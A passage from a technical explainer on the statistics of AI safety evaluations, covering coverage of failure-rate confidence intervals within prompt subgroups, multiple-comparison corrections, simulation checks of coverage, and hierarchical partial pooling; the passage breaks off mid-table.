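A frequentist can reply that Neyman's guarantee never applied to one particular result, and that a critic who can choose any subset of the data afterward can find fault with nearly every method. Casella notes that even Student's t interval, the standard interval for the mean of normal measurements, has less than 95% coverage in samples where the usual test rejects a mean of zero. But in 1976 G. K. Robinson proved that the t interval has no negatively biased relevant subset, meaning that for any A, the shortfall becomes arbitrarily small or disappears at some parameter values. Robinson concluded that requiring no shortfall at all would be too strict, and that ruling out relevant subsets was about right.

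The choice of what to condition on isn't automatic either. Basu constructed a case in which Fisher's argument from ancillary statistics leads to an unacceptable set of comparison samples. *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* (Lee, 2026) continues the dispute, arguing that "it either covers or it doesn't" is not the only legitimate reading of a single interval.

Casella shows that a method has no negatively biased relevant subset if, for some prior distribution, the reported set always has a posterior probability of at least 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for failure counts meets this condition because it always contains the Jeffreys interval, which has 95% posterior probability under the Jeffreys prior. So when the number of prompts in a subgroup is fixed, there is no collection of failure counts for which the interval's coverage, given that the count is in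 that collection, is below 95% at every failure rate.

### Many subgroups at once

A 95% guarantee for each subgroup is not a 95% guarantee for all of them together. If ten independent intervals each have exactly 95% coverage, the probability that all ten contain their true rates is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. (Clopper–Pearson intervals usually do better because their coverage is usually above 95%.)

The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing the permitted error rate among the subgroups. With K subgroups, the evaluator computes each interval at a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/K. The probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate miss probabilities, so

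P( at least one interval misses ) ≤ K × 0.05/K = 0.05.

This holds even if the intervals depend on each other. With three subgroups, each interval needs a confidence level of 98.3%. In the 200-prompt example, the intervals become 0.01% to 5.6% for direct requests, 0.2% to 13.6% for role-play prompts, and 6.6% to 54.0% for the less common language. The evaluator can still conclude that the failure rate is higher for the less common language than for direct requests, because their intervals don't overlap. The evaluator can't conclude from these intervals that it is also higher than for role-play prompts.

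Whether to correct the intervals for multiple subgroups depends on how people will use the results. A team that deploys the model in only one language, chosen beforehand, needs 95% coverage for that language and can use its ordinary interval. A developer who claims that the failure rate is below 5% in every language needs intervals that are all correct at once. An evaluator who picks one subgroup to highlight after seeing the results also needs a correction, even if the report gives only one interval.

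*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) describes a simulation of that last problem. It generates 100 independent estimates with a standard deviation of 1 and constructs an ordinary 90% interval for only the largest. If all 100 true values are zero, the interval contains zero only when the largest estimate is below 1.645, so coverage is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, instead of the nominal 90%. If one true value is 7 and the others are zero, that one nearly always produces the largest estimate, and coverage is close to 90%.

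The error is smaller with fewer subgroups, but it can still matter. Suppose ten subgroups each have 20 prompts and a true failure rate of 10%. The highest observed rate among them averages 21%. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the subgroup with that rate misses the true rate 11% of the time, compared with 1% for a subgroup chosen before the test. With 50 such subgroups, it misses 43% of the time. All these misses make the model look worse than it is. A developer who reports only the subgroup with the lowest observed rate makes the model look better than it is, which is more dangerous in a safety claim.

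*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes two ways to correct for choosing the subgroup with the largest estimate. The first uses intervals that cover all subgroups simultaneously, such as Bonferroni intervals, so the chosen subgroup's interval is valid however the evaluator chose it. The second calculates coverage only over samples in which the same subgroup would have had the largest estimate. A hybrid uses the second method when one estimate is clearly larger than the others and the first when it isn't. The hybrid still has the right coverage overall, but not conditional on which subgroup was chosen.

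*Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) warns that some methods that pool information across subgroups have roughly the right coverage on average over groups, but much lower coverage for a group whose true mean is far from the rest. These methods could therefore have low coverage for an unusually unsafe subgroup.

Corrections for ten subgroups do not account for an eleventh that the evaluator defines after seeing the results. In the 200-prompt example, the evaluator could define a subgroup as the eight prompts that failed. Its observed failure rate would be 100%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from 63% to 100%, even though the evaluator chose those prompts only because they failed. Searching for a phrase or topic that the failing prompts share is a milder version of the same error.

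An evaluator who searches for subgroups has to correct for every subgroup the search could have found. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to bound a model's performance on a collection of subgroups simultaneously, even if the collection is infinite. But the bootstrap is a large-sample method, so it suits datasets with thousands of cases better than a safety test with eight failures.

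### Why no method covers every possible subgroup

Several mathematical results show that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual prompt, or even for every subgroup that anyone might define. Most of these results concern conformal prediction, which produces a set that should contain a new outcome.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 units. Conformal prediction can make such statements correct for 95% of all patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for older ones. Each patient would prefer a guarantee for people with exactly their own features:

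P( Y_new ∈ C(X_new) | X_new = x ) ≥ 0.95 for almost every x and every possible distribution of the data.

Here X_new is the patient's features, Y_new is the outcome and C is the prediction set. Vovk proved, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, that no useful method can meet this requirement if the features vary so finely that no exact combination repeats. For a numerical outcome, the prediction set must usually be infinitely long. For a pass/fail outcome, the set must include "pass" at least 95% of the time and "fail" at least 95% of the time, so at least 90% of the sets contain both and predict nothing.

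The reason is that a finite sample almost certainly contains no one with exactly the features x. The outcomes could be completely different in a tiny region around x, and the data would look the same. A method that has to work for every possible distribution must allow for this.

Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to require 95% coverage only for subgroups that make up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet this requirement is to use a method that misses at most 0.05 × δ of all outcomes, because its misses then can't exceed 5% of any such subgroup. If δ is 10%, this means using 99.5% prediction sets for everyone. They proved that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must hold for every subgroup with a share of at least δ.

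These results limit prediction sets, but a similar one applies to failure rates. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers an interval for the failure probability at each feature value, which here would mean at each individual prompt. Even though coverage only has to be 95% on average over new prompts, the average length of the interval has a lower limit that doesn't shrink as the sample grows if no prompt ever repeats.

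Three imaginary models show why. The first fails with probability 4% on every prompt. The second always fails on a random 4% of prompts, and the third fails half the time on a random 8% of prompts; neither fails on any others. With one response per prompt and no repeats, all three produce the same kind of data: failures on about 4% of prompts, with no visible pattern. No method can tell them apart, so its intervals must be valid for all three. If the intervals never contained 50%, they would miss the third model's true failure probability on 8% of prompts. To keep the misses down to 5%, they must contain 50% at least three-eighths of the time, even if the real model is the first one.

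Barber's formula accounts for all such possibilities. For a constant failure rate of 4% and a confidence level of 95%, the average length is at least 40 percentage points, whether the evaluator tests 200 prompts or 200 million. For a constant rate of 10%, it is at least 75 points. In contrast, the length of an interval for the overall failure rate shrinks towards zero as the number of prompts grows.

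Whether an interval can become very short depends on whether feature values repeat in the sample. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that when the features can take M different values, the interval's length can shrink to zero if M is much smaller than the square of the sample size, but not if M is much larger. The square appears because the number of pairs that could match grows with the square of the sample size. This is also why a group of only 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. With 200 prompts, the square is 40,000, far below the number of different prompts that people could send.

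Someone evaluating a language model can send it the same prompt many times. If 100 independent runs of one prompt produce no failures, the Clopper–Pearson interval for that prompt's failure probability is 0% to 3.6%. Vovk makes the same exception for feature values with a positive probability, since a large enough sample will contain many examples of them. But this works only for prompts the evaluator reruns. To say anything precise about an untested prompt, the evaluator needs a further assumption, such as that similar prompts have similar failure rates.

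A few predefined subgroups avoid the impossibility results in the same way. A random sample can contain many role-play prompts even if no two have the same wording, and each one is a fresh observation of the subgroup's average rate. Lei and Wasserman use this fact to build prediction sets with guaranteed coverage in every cell of a fixed partition. Barber and colleagues show more generally that useful guarantees are possible when the collection of subgroups is simple enough for the sample size. (For prediction sets, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, propose measures of how far coverage varies with the features.)

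The target is also easier, because the Clopper–Pearson interval for role-play prompts only has to contain their average failure rate. It doesn't matter whether every such prompt fails 3% of the time or 3% of them always fail and the rest never do. Barber uses "blur" for the average gap between individual prompts' failure probabilities and the subgroup's average. The interval is valid for the average however large the blur is, but it is a good guide to an individual prompt only if the blur is small.

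Narrower subgroups may hide less variation in failure rates, but each contains fewer prompts. If an evaluator divides 200 prompts equally among 20 subgroups, a subgroup with no failures in its 10 prompts has a 95% interval from 0% to 31%, or from 0% to 49% after a Bonferroni correction for all 20 subgroups.

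## How can coverage within subgroups be checked?

An evaluator who reports an interval of 8.7% to 49.1% for the less common language can't tell from that one evaluation whether the method has 95% coverage. Coverage is how often intervals from repeated evaluations contain the true failure rate. Rerunning the evaluation hundreds of times would supply the repetitions but not the true rate. The evaluator can instead check coverage by simulating many evaluations with a known failure rate, or by drawing many small samples from a very large evaluation and treating the rate in the full set as the truth.

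### Simulated evaluations with known failure rates

Dalmasso and colleagues include a simulation check in their framework. It has four steps.

1. Draw a parameter value θ at random from a distribution that covers every plausible value.
2. Simulate a data set at that θ and compute a confidence set with the method under test.
3. Record W = 1 if the set contains θ, and W = 0 if it doesn't.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, then regress W on θ.

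The average of W at a given θ is the coverage at that θ, so the regression estimates coverage at every parameter value at once. The check works for any method, including a textbook formula. If the method uses cutoffs learned from simulations, the check needs new simulations, because the cutoffs fit the simulations they were learned from too well.

In the 200-prompt example, θ is a list of three failure rates. In each repetition, the evaluator draws a rate for each subgroup, simulates 120 direct requests, 60 role-play prompts and 20 prompts in the less common language, and records whether each subgroup's interval contains the drawn rate. This gives three values of W, one for each subgroup's regression.

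For simple counts, the evaluator can also calculate coverage exactly by adding the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain the true rate. The table shows the exact coverage of three nominal 95% intervals at true rates of 1%, 3% and 25%.

| Prompt subgroup | True rate | Wald, subgroup's own count | Clopper–Pearson, subgroup's own count | Clopper–Pearson, pooled count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
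| Direct requests | 1% | 70% | 99% | 17% |
| Role-play prompts | 3% | 84% | 99% | 91% |
| Less common language | 25% | 89% | 96% | almost 0% |

(The pooled figures differ slightly from the 19% and 89% given earlier, which allowed the subgroup sizes to vary.)

A correct simulation should reproduce these figures. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, a tutorial for medical statisticians, recommends including a method with known properties where possible, because even very small coding errors can produce misleading results.

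The regressions would show the Wald interval's coverage falling towards zero as a subgroup's own rate approaches zero. The pooled interval fails differently, because its coverage for one subgroup depends on the rates in the others. Suppose the role-play rate stays at 3%. The pooled interval contains it 97% of the time if the other two rates are also 3%, and 91% of the time at the rates in the table. If the rate for the less common language rises to 50%, coverage for role-play drops to 30%. The regression for each subgroup therefore needs all three rates as inputs. A regression on the role-play rate alone would average over the other two and could hide the failure.

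To find the cause of low coverage, the tutorial suggests calculating how often the interval contains the method's average estimate, rather than how often it contains the true value. In this example, the pooled estimate averages 4%, and the pooled interval contains 4% about 98% of the time. The interval is therefore wide enough, but it is centred on the wrong rate for role-play prompts. The Wald interval is centred on an estimate that is right on average, so its low coverage comes from its width and shape.

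The regression assumes that coverage changes smoothly with the parameter, but coverage jumps when the data are counts. With 100 prompts, the Wilson interval's coverage dips in a narrow range just below a failure rate of 0.18%, and a smooth curve fitted to rates from 0% to 50% would miss the dip. An evaluator should calculate exact coverage when possible, and otherwise run extra simulations at several fixed low rates.

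A finding of correct coverage also depends on the number of simulations. In their particle-physics example, Dalmasso and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 500 simulations spread over three parameters. They labelled coverage correct wherever a band of two standard deviations around the estimate included the nominal 90%. Even if all 500 simulations had used the same parameter values, the standard error would have been 1.3 percentage points, so they could easily have labelled coverage slightly below 90% as correct. The check also can't detect errors in the simulator.

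### How many repetitions are enough?

If a method's coverage at some fixed failure rate is c, an estimate from R independent repetitions has a standard error of

√( c(1 − c)/R ).

When coverage is near 95%, 200 repetitions estimate it with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which *A Bayesian likely responder approach for the analysis of randomized controlled trials* (2025) reports for its own simulations. According to the tutorial, 1,900 repetitions reduce the standard error to 0.5 points. The standard error is largest at 50% coverage, and if coverage could be that low, reducing it to 0.5 points requires 10,000 repetitions.

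With 200 repetitions, a method whose true coverage is 90% would produce a coverage estimate at least two standard errors below 95% about 63% of the time. The check would therefore miss this failure in more than a third of attempts. Each subgroup needs enough repetitions of its own, since 1,900 repetitions split among 19 subgroups leave only 100 for each.

Researchers often ignore this uncertainty. The tutorial reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from one volume of the journal *Statistics in Medicine*, and 93 did not mention the standard error of their results. Of the 87 that stated the number of repetitions, only four gave a reason for it.

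AI evaluation papers also sometimes use few repetitions. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method that updates an interval during an evaluation and stops when the interval is narrow enough. Its main experiments on real language-model data used 50 random seeds for each configuration. Even with no misses in 50 runs, a 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate would extend to 7.1%, so 50 runs are too few to show that a single configuration's miss rate is below 5%. The paper instead pools the runs within each dataset and reports Wilson intervals around the pooled miss rates, all of which were below 5%. Pooling gives a more precise estimate, but of average coverage, which could conceal a configuration with a higher miss rate.

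The lowest of many coverage estimates tends to be too low, because picking the lowest favors estimates that fell by chance. Suppose a method has exactly 95% coverage in 12 scenarios. If an evaluator runs 300 repetitions of each, the lowest of the 12 estimates will average about 93%. With 2,000 repetitions, it will average about 94.2%. Arawjo used 2,000 repetitions for intervals around a single score and 300 for paired comparisons, so the worst-case figures for the comparisons are more exposed to this bias. An evaluator can remove the bias by rerunning the worst scenario with new random numbers and reporting only the new estimate.

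The check should also use the confidence level the evaluator plans to report. Bowyer and colleagues tested 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%. An evaluator who applies a Bonferroni correction to three subgroups needs to know the coverage of 98.3% intervals, and a method that performs well at 95% may not at 98.3%.

### Small samples from a large evaluation

Simulated outcomes may not resemble real ones, so Arawjo also tested intervals on logged results from real models. To apply this approach to a subgroup, an evaluator takes a log with many prompts from that subgroup and calculates the failure rate for all of them. The evaluator then draws a small random sample of those prompts, computes an interval from it, records whether the interval contains the failure rate for all of them, and repeats the process.

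Sampling without replacement, so that no prompt appears twice in a sample, makes coverage look too good. If the log has N prompts from the subgroup, a fraction p of them failures, the share of failures in a sample of n has variance

p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1).

Independent draws from a population would give only the first factor. The second factor is below 1 whenever the sample has more than one prompt, because the sampled prompts are also part of the full log, whose rate is treated as the truth. When n equals N, the sample rate always equals the full-log rate, so every interval that includes its own estimate also includes the full-log rate.

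How large this effect is depends on what share of the log each sample contains. Under the normal approximation, methods with true coverage of 95% and 90% would appear to have the following coverage.

| Share of the log in each sample | True coverage 95% | True coverage 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1% | 90.2% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 91.7% |
| 30% | 98.1% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 98.0% |

A method with 90% coverage would therefore seem to meet a 95% standard if each sample contained 30% of the log. The effect is similar in a small subgroup. Suppose a log has 40 prompts in the less common language, 10 of them failures, and the evaluator repeatedly draws 20 of the 40. By exact calculation, the Wald interval contains the full-log rate 97% of the time, compared with 89% for independent draws at the same failure rate.

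This is a serious problem for subgroups, because a large log can still contain few prompts of a particular kind. HarmBench's smallest category has 22 requests, so a sample of 20 would leave out only two, and the check would barely test coverage for new prompts.

Drawing with replacement removes the effect, because each draw is then independent and fails with probability p. The log acts as the population, and the draws add no information about prompts outside it. If the evaluator wants coverage for a wider population, the log's failure rate must be a very accurate estimate of that population's rate. For simulations whose true value has to be estimated, the tutorial likewise recommends a data set large enough to make the error in that estimate negligible.

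If the target is the rate on the full log, sampling without replacement is appropriate, and the interval can be narrower. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) estimates language models' scores on a large test set from a sample of it. It constructs bounds within each stratum of the test set using the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the exact probabilities for sampling without replacement. Unlike Wald intervals, the resulting intervals have a positive width even when all the sampled predictions in a stratum agree.

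When the evaluator draws single pass/fail results independently and with replacement, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution exactly, regardless of the prompts or how the model produced its answers. The real data then contribute only a realistic failure rate, and the check otherwise repeats the binomial calculation. The check is more informative if the samples preserve features that the binomial model leaves out. For example, if future evaluations will use ten variants of each attack template, the evaluator should draw whole templates from the log. Drawing individual prompts would break up the groups and hide the effect of the correlation within them.

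### Measuring how uneven coverage is

An evaluator can list the coverage of each subgroup when there are only three, but a summary is useful when there are hundreds of combinations of language, harm category and attack style. Braun and colleagues compare several summaries for conformal prediction, which gives each case, such as a prompt or a patient, a set that should contain its outcome. Here X denotes the features of a case, and Z is 1 if the set contained the outcome and 0 if not.

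The coverage gap divides cases into G groups, calculates the observed coverage C_g in each, and averages the distances from the nominal level:

coverage gap = (1/G) × Σ_g |C_g − 0.95|.

Even with perfect coverage, this measure is usually above zero because of chance. With 200 cases in each group, it would average about 1.2 percentage points. It also treats overcoverage as an error, so the Clopper–Pearson intervals in the earlier table have a coverage gap of 3.2 points even though all three have coverage above 95%.

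Worst-slab coverage searches for a region with low coverage instead of using fixed groups. A slab is the set of cases for which some weighted sum of the features, v·X, lies between two numbers a and b. The measure is the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a share δ of the cases:

worst-slab coverage = min C(v, a, b), over slabs with a share of at least δ.

The estimated worst-slab coverage is a minimum over many noisy estimates, so it has the same downward bias as the worst of 12 scenarios. Braun and colleagues simulated cases with exactly 80% coverage everywhere and searched 1,000 slabs. The estimated worst-slab coverage fell as they added features, even though coverage did not depend on any of them.

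Their own measure, the excess risk of the target coverage, treats the problem as one of prediction. If coverage is 95% for every kind of case, nobody can predict Z from X better than by always giving a probability of 95%. If a classifier can, coverage must vary. Write p(x) for the true coverage among cases with features x, and ℓ for a loss function that rewards accurate probabilities. The excess risk is

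E[ ℓ(0.95, Z) ] − E[ ℓ(p(X), Z) ].

With squared error as the loss, this equals the average squared distance between p(X) and 0.95. Another choice of loss gives the average absolute distance, which is easier to interpret and to estimate. Since p is unknown, the evaluator trains a classifier h to predict Z, and calculates

E[ sign(h(X) − 0.95) × (Z − 0.95) ].

The classifier only has to predict whether coverage is above or below 95%. For each kind of case, a correct prediction adds the distance between coverage and 95% to the total, and a wrong one subtracts it. The expected result is therefore a lower bound on the true average distance, and a better classifier gives a higher value. An estimate from a finite number of cases can still be too high by chance. The evaluator must also test the classifier on cases it did not train on, usually by cross-validation, or it could appear to find patterns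 in noise.

To compare the measures, Braun and colleagues generated data with eight features, only one of which affected how variable the outcome was. One method gave every case a prediction set of the same width. It had about 90% coverage overall, but its coverage for individual cases differed from 90% by an average of 9.8 percentage points. The other method used the true distribution and had exactly 90% coverage for every case. The results below are for 1,500 test cases.

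| Measure | Same-width sets | Exact 90% coverage everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |
| Excess risk, absolute version | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

Only the excess risk clearly distinguished the two methods. The coverage gap was nearly the same for both even with 5,000 cases, and the exact method still appeared to fail on worst-slab coverage with 50,000. The excess risk's small negative value is consistent with chance, since its standard deviation over repeated runs was 0.9 points.

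The coverage gap did badly here because an automatic clustering method chose the groups using all eight features, so most groups mixed cases with high and low coverage. An evaluator who had grouped cases by the one relevant feature would have found the problem. This result is therefore a reason for caution about automatic grouping, not about subgroups an evaluator defines for good reasons before the test.

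Applying these measures to failure rates requires repeated evaluations, either simulated or drawn from a log. A single new case is enough to check a conformal prediction set, but a single prompt isn't enough to check whether an interval contains the true failure rate. Each repetition supplies one row of data per subgroup. Z records whether the interval contained the subgroup's true rate, and X can include the subgroup's name, its size and the true rates in all the subgroups. Rows from the same repetition must stay in the same cross-validation fold, because their outcomes may be related.

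X should not include the observed number of failures, because even a valid method such as the t interval can have uneven coverage when an evaluator groups the repetitions by their results. In the tutorial's 30,000 simulated samples, the t interval's coverage was 91.5% among the third of samples with the smallest estimated standard errors and 98.0% among the third with the largest. The tutorial does not treat this as a fault in the method.

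Intervals for counts need a further change, since their coverage should be at least 95% rather than exactly 95%. Braun and colleagues show how to separate undercoverage from overcoverage. For the absolute version, the undercoverage part is

E[ (0.95 − Z) × 1{h(X) < 0.95} ],

where the last factor is 1 if the classifier predicts coverage below 95% and 0 otherwise. With equal numbers of repetitions for the three subgroups at the rates in the earlier table, a perfect classifier would give 14 percentage points for the Wald interval and zero for Clopper–Pearson.

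When there are many subgroups and rates, the excess risk usefully complements Dalmasso and colleagues' regression. The regression shows where coverage seems low, but its error band depends on the model being suitable. Testing the predictions on new repetitions shows whether the pattern is real.

### Small subgroups and unusual subgroups

Low coverage can have different causes in different subgroups, as an audit of Alzheimer's predictions shows. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested prediction bands for patients' future brain measurements and cognitive scores. Later visits revealed the outcomes, so the researchers could check coverage on real data. The data came from one group of 400 people and another of 658, and for most attributes the researchers chose the highest-risk subgroup before checking coverage.

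The paper reports undercoverage in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, prediction model and confidence level. The abstract attributes all 57 to bands calibrated on the whole population, but the detailed results don't support that. Population-wide bands undercovered in 44% of the high-risk subgroups, and bands calibrated separately for each subgroup undercovered in 71%. The 57 therefore appears to include every combination in which at least one of the two methods undercovered.

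Separate bands failed mainly in small subgroups. For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, separate 95% bands had only 58% coverage. The prediction errors of earlier patients determine the width of a conformal band. With n earlier patients, the widest finite band extends to the largest of their errors. A new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so this band contains the new outcome with probability n/(n + 1). Coverage can therefore be at most 91% with ten patients, and 95% coverage requires at least 19.

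Population-wide bands failed in subgroups with unusually large prediction errors. For patients who scored above 4 on the CDR-SB, a scale of dementia severity, the 90% band covered 82.5% of visits. More data from the whole population would not fix this, because the band would still be too narrow for those patients. The 82.5% comes from only 40 visits, and even if they were independent, its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would be 67% to 93%, which includes the nominal 90%. The stronger evidence is that coverage in subgroups defined by clinical risk fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9), while demographic subgroups had no shortfall on average.

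The remedies also differed by subgroup. For carriers of the gene variant, a large subgroup with unusual errors, separate calibration raised the coverage of 90% bands from 88.9% to 91.6%. Adding data to the population-wide band without separating the subgroup lowered the carriers' coverage to 86.2%. For patients who scored above 4 on the CDR-SB, separate 95% bands had 72.5% coverage because there were too few patients to calibrate them. Zhong and colleagues raised this to 95.0% by reusing prediction errors from other parts of the cross-validation. Carriers who also scored above 4 were few and had unusual errors. With about 12 visits for calibration, their 95% bands reached only 91% coverage after all the remedies.

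Failure-rate intervals have similar problems, but the Clopper–Pearson interval keeps its coverage when there are few prompts by becoming wider. The Wald interval loses coverage with few prompts, and a pooled interval can miss the failure rate of an unusual subgroup however many prompts there are.

An evaluator who finds low coverage in a simulation can tell these causes apart by rerunning it with every subgroup ten times as large. For the less common language, with a true rate of 25%, the Wald interval's coverage then rises from 89% to about 94%. For role-play prompts, the pooled interval's coverage falls from 91% to about 30%, because the interval narrows around the overall rate of 4% while the role-play rate is still 3%.

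## Can small subgroups borrow data from one another without losing coverage?

An interval computed only from a subgroup's own prompts keeps its coverage, but with 20 prompts it can run from 8.7% to 49.1%. Pooling all the prompts gives a narrow interval that may be centred on the wrong rate for that subgroup. Partial pooling is a compromise that relies mostly on a subgroup's own prompts when there are many of them, and mostly on the other subgroups when there are few. This makes the estimates more accurate on average, but the intervals can have very low coverage for a subgroup that is unlike the rest.

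### How partial pooling works

A hierarchical model treats the subgroup failure rates as random draws from a common distribution. For counts, the simplest version uses a beta distribution:

θ_g ~ Beta(a, b), and X_g ~ Binomial(n_g, θ_g).

If a subgroup has x failures in n prompts, the posterior distribution of its rate is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The mean of that distribution is a weighted average of the subgroup's observed rate and the overall mean:

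(a + x)/(a + b + n) = w × x/n + (1 − w) × a/(a + b), with w = n/(n + a + b).

The common distribution therefore acts like a + b extra prompts, a of which failed. This pulls each subgroup's estimate towards the overall mean, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. For example, a Beta(2, 48) distribution has a mean of 4% and counts as 50 extra prompts. If 5 of a subgroup's 20 prompts fail, the estimate is 7/70, or 10%, instead of the observed 25%. If 50 of 200 fail, which is also 25%, the estimate is 20.8%.

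Analysts usually estimate a and b from the subgroups themselves. If the observed rates differ by little more than chance would produce, the estimate of a + b is large, which pulls each subgroup's estimated rate strongly toward the prior mean. An empirical Bayes analysis uses a single best estimate of a and b, while a fully Bayesian one gives them a prior distribution.

Suppose the true subgroup rates follow a Beta(2, 48) distribution and each subgroup has ten prompts. The root-mean-square error of the observed rates is 6.1 percentage points, and partial pooling reduces it to 2.5. Without pooling, each subgroup would need 60 prompts to match that error. But an evaluator who ignored the ten prompts and reported the distribution's mean, 4%, for every subgroup would have an error of 2.7 points, so nearly all the improvement comes from the other subgroups' data.

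### Partial pooling in AI evaluations

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe software that the UK AI Security Institute has published for this kind of analysis. Their models use a normal distribution for the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of a beta distribution for the rate. They argue that large-sample methods need 20 to 30 results per group, and that evaluators will often have fewer because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars. Partial pooling still gives stable estimates with fewer results.

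One example from Luettgau and colleagues compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. With this much data, the estimates of 47% and 84% are close to the raw scores. The statistical model's prior for the spread between domains is a half-normal distribution with a scale of only 0.1 in log-odds. This prior hardly matters with thousands of questions, but it could dominate the result with 20. If the spread is 0.1 and the typical failure rate is 4%, about 95% of subgroups have failure rates between 3.3% and 4.8%. An evaluator who used this prior for small subgroups would therefore get estimates close to the average almost regardless of the data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what the priors imply before fitting the model, which should reveal the problem.

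Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, illustrate the beta-binomial model with two AI models and three tasks, the smallest of which has 200 questions. Model B's true accuracy is 2.5 percentage points higher than model A's on the smallest task and the same on the other two. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy included zero, while the beta-binomial model's interval showed that B was better. However, the prior for each AI model carried as much weight as 4,000 questions and was centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B. The priors therefore already favoured B, so the example is weak evidence that pooling can extract more information from 200 questions.

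Keller and colleagues estimated generalized accuracy with mixed models, which pooled information across individual questions rather than across subgroups. They found that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 AI models. NIST says that analysts can check some of the extra assumptions that mixed models require.

The choice of prior matters most for the smallest subgroups. With 5 failures in 20 prompts, a prior with a mean of 4% gives an estimate of 10% if it is given the weight of 50 prompts, and 18% if it is given the weight of 10. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of plausible priors and reports the range of results. The range shows how much the results depend on the prior, but this approach protects an unusual subgroup only if the set includes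 a prior that allows for such a subgroup.

### Coverage for an unusual subgroup

Suppose an evaluator uses the Beta(2, 48) prior for a subgroup of 20 prompts whose true failure rate is 25%. After x failures, the posterior is Beta(2 + x, 68 − x), and the 95% credible interval contains 25% only if the posterior probability of a rate above 25% is at least 2.5%. That probability is 1.2% after eight failures and just over 2.5% after nine.

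The interval therefore contains the true rate only when at least nine of the 20 prompts fail. At a true rate of 25%, this happens 4.1% of the time, which is the actual coverage of the nominal 95% interval. The most likely result, five failures, gives an interval of 4.2% to 18.0%.

The next table compares coverage at several true rates, all for 20 prompts.

| True rate | Credible interval, Beta(2, 48) prior | Clopper–Pearson |
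|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 4% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| 15% | 35.2% | 97.8% |
| 20% | 8.7% | 97.8% |
| 25% | 4.1% | 96.2% |

Average coverage can reach 95% even when a subgroup with a high failure rate has low coverage. If 19 subgroups have a true rate of 4% and one has a rate of 25%, coverage averages 95.1% over the 20. If subgroup rates follow the prior, average coverage is exactly 95%, for the same reason as with a uniform prior. Only about one subgroup in 76,000 would then have a rate of 25% or more, so low coverage in such subgroups barely affects the average.

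If the prior is wrong, even average coverage can be too low. In *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*, Lei and Si (2025) tested credible intervals with a prior centred on 50%. Coverage fell below 95% when the true rate was outside roughly 25% to 75%. Averaged over all rates from 0 to 100%, coverage was 81% with 5 observations and 88% with 50.

The same thing happens with continuous measurements. Let σ be the standard error of a subgroup's own estimate, and suppose the subgroup means follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, give the coverage of the 95% credible interval for a subgroup whose true mean is θ:

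Φ(d + c) − Φ(d − c), with d = σ(θ − μ)/τ² and c = 1.96 √(1 + σ²/τ²),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If σ = τ, coverage is 99.4% for a subgroup exactly at the mean, 78% for one two standard deviations away, and 11% for one four standard deviations away. The interval is too narrow for the distant subgroups and is centred on an estimate that shrinkage has biased.

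Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, also warns against mistaking a precise estimate of a group's average for a precise estimate of each member. If thousands of students each answer 20 test questions, an analyst can estimate very precisely the average ability of everyone who got 15 right. But the interval for any one of those students can become very short only if that student answers more questions. Likewise, data from many subgroups can show the average failure rate among those with 5 failures in 20 prompts, while the rate of any one such subgroup stays uncertain.

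The 4.1% figure assumes a fixed prior. If the evaluator instead estimates a and b from all the subgroups, the unusual subgroup's own failures widen the fitted prior, which usually raises that subgroup's coverage, though perhaps not by much.

### A simulation with school test scores

Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, studied pooling in the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, which does not publish average scores for groups with fewer than 62 students. They simulated a population of eighth graders whose scores resembled the published mathematics results, so they knew the true average of every group. They drew 100 samples from ten states that resembled the national pattern and 100 from ten that did not. Each sample had up to 30 schools per state and 30 students per school. The target groups were combinations of state and race or ethnicity with fewer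 than 62 sampled students.

The standard hierarchical model lets each state have its own overall level but assumes that the differences between racial groups are the same in every state. The new model also lets those differences vary by state, and estimates separately how much each one varies. The less a difference varies, the more data the model borrows from other states to estimate it.

| States | Model | Average coverage of 95% intervals | Average error, in points |
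|---|---|---|---|
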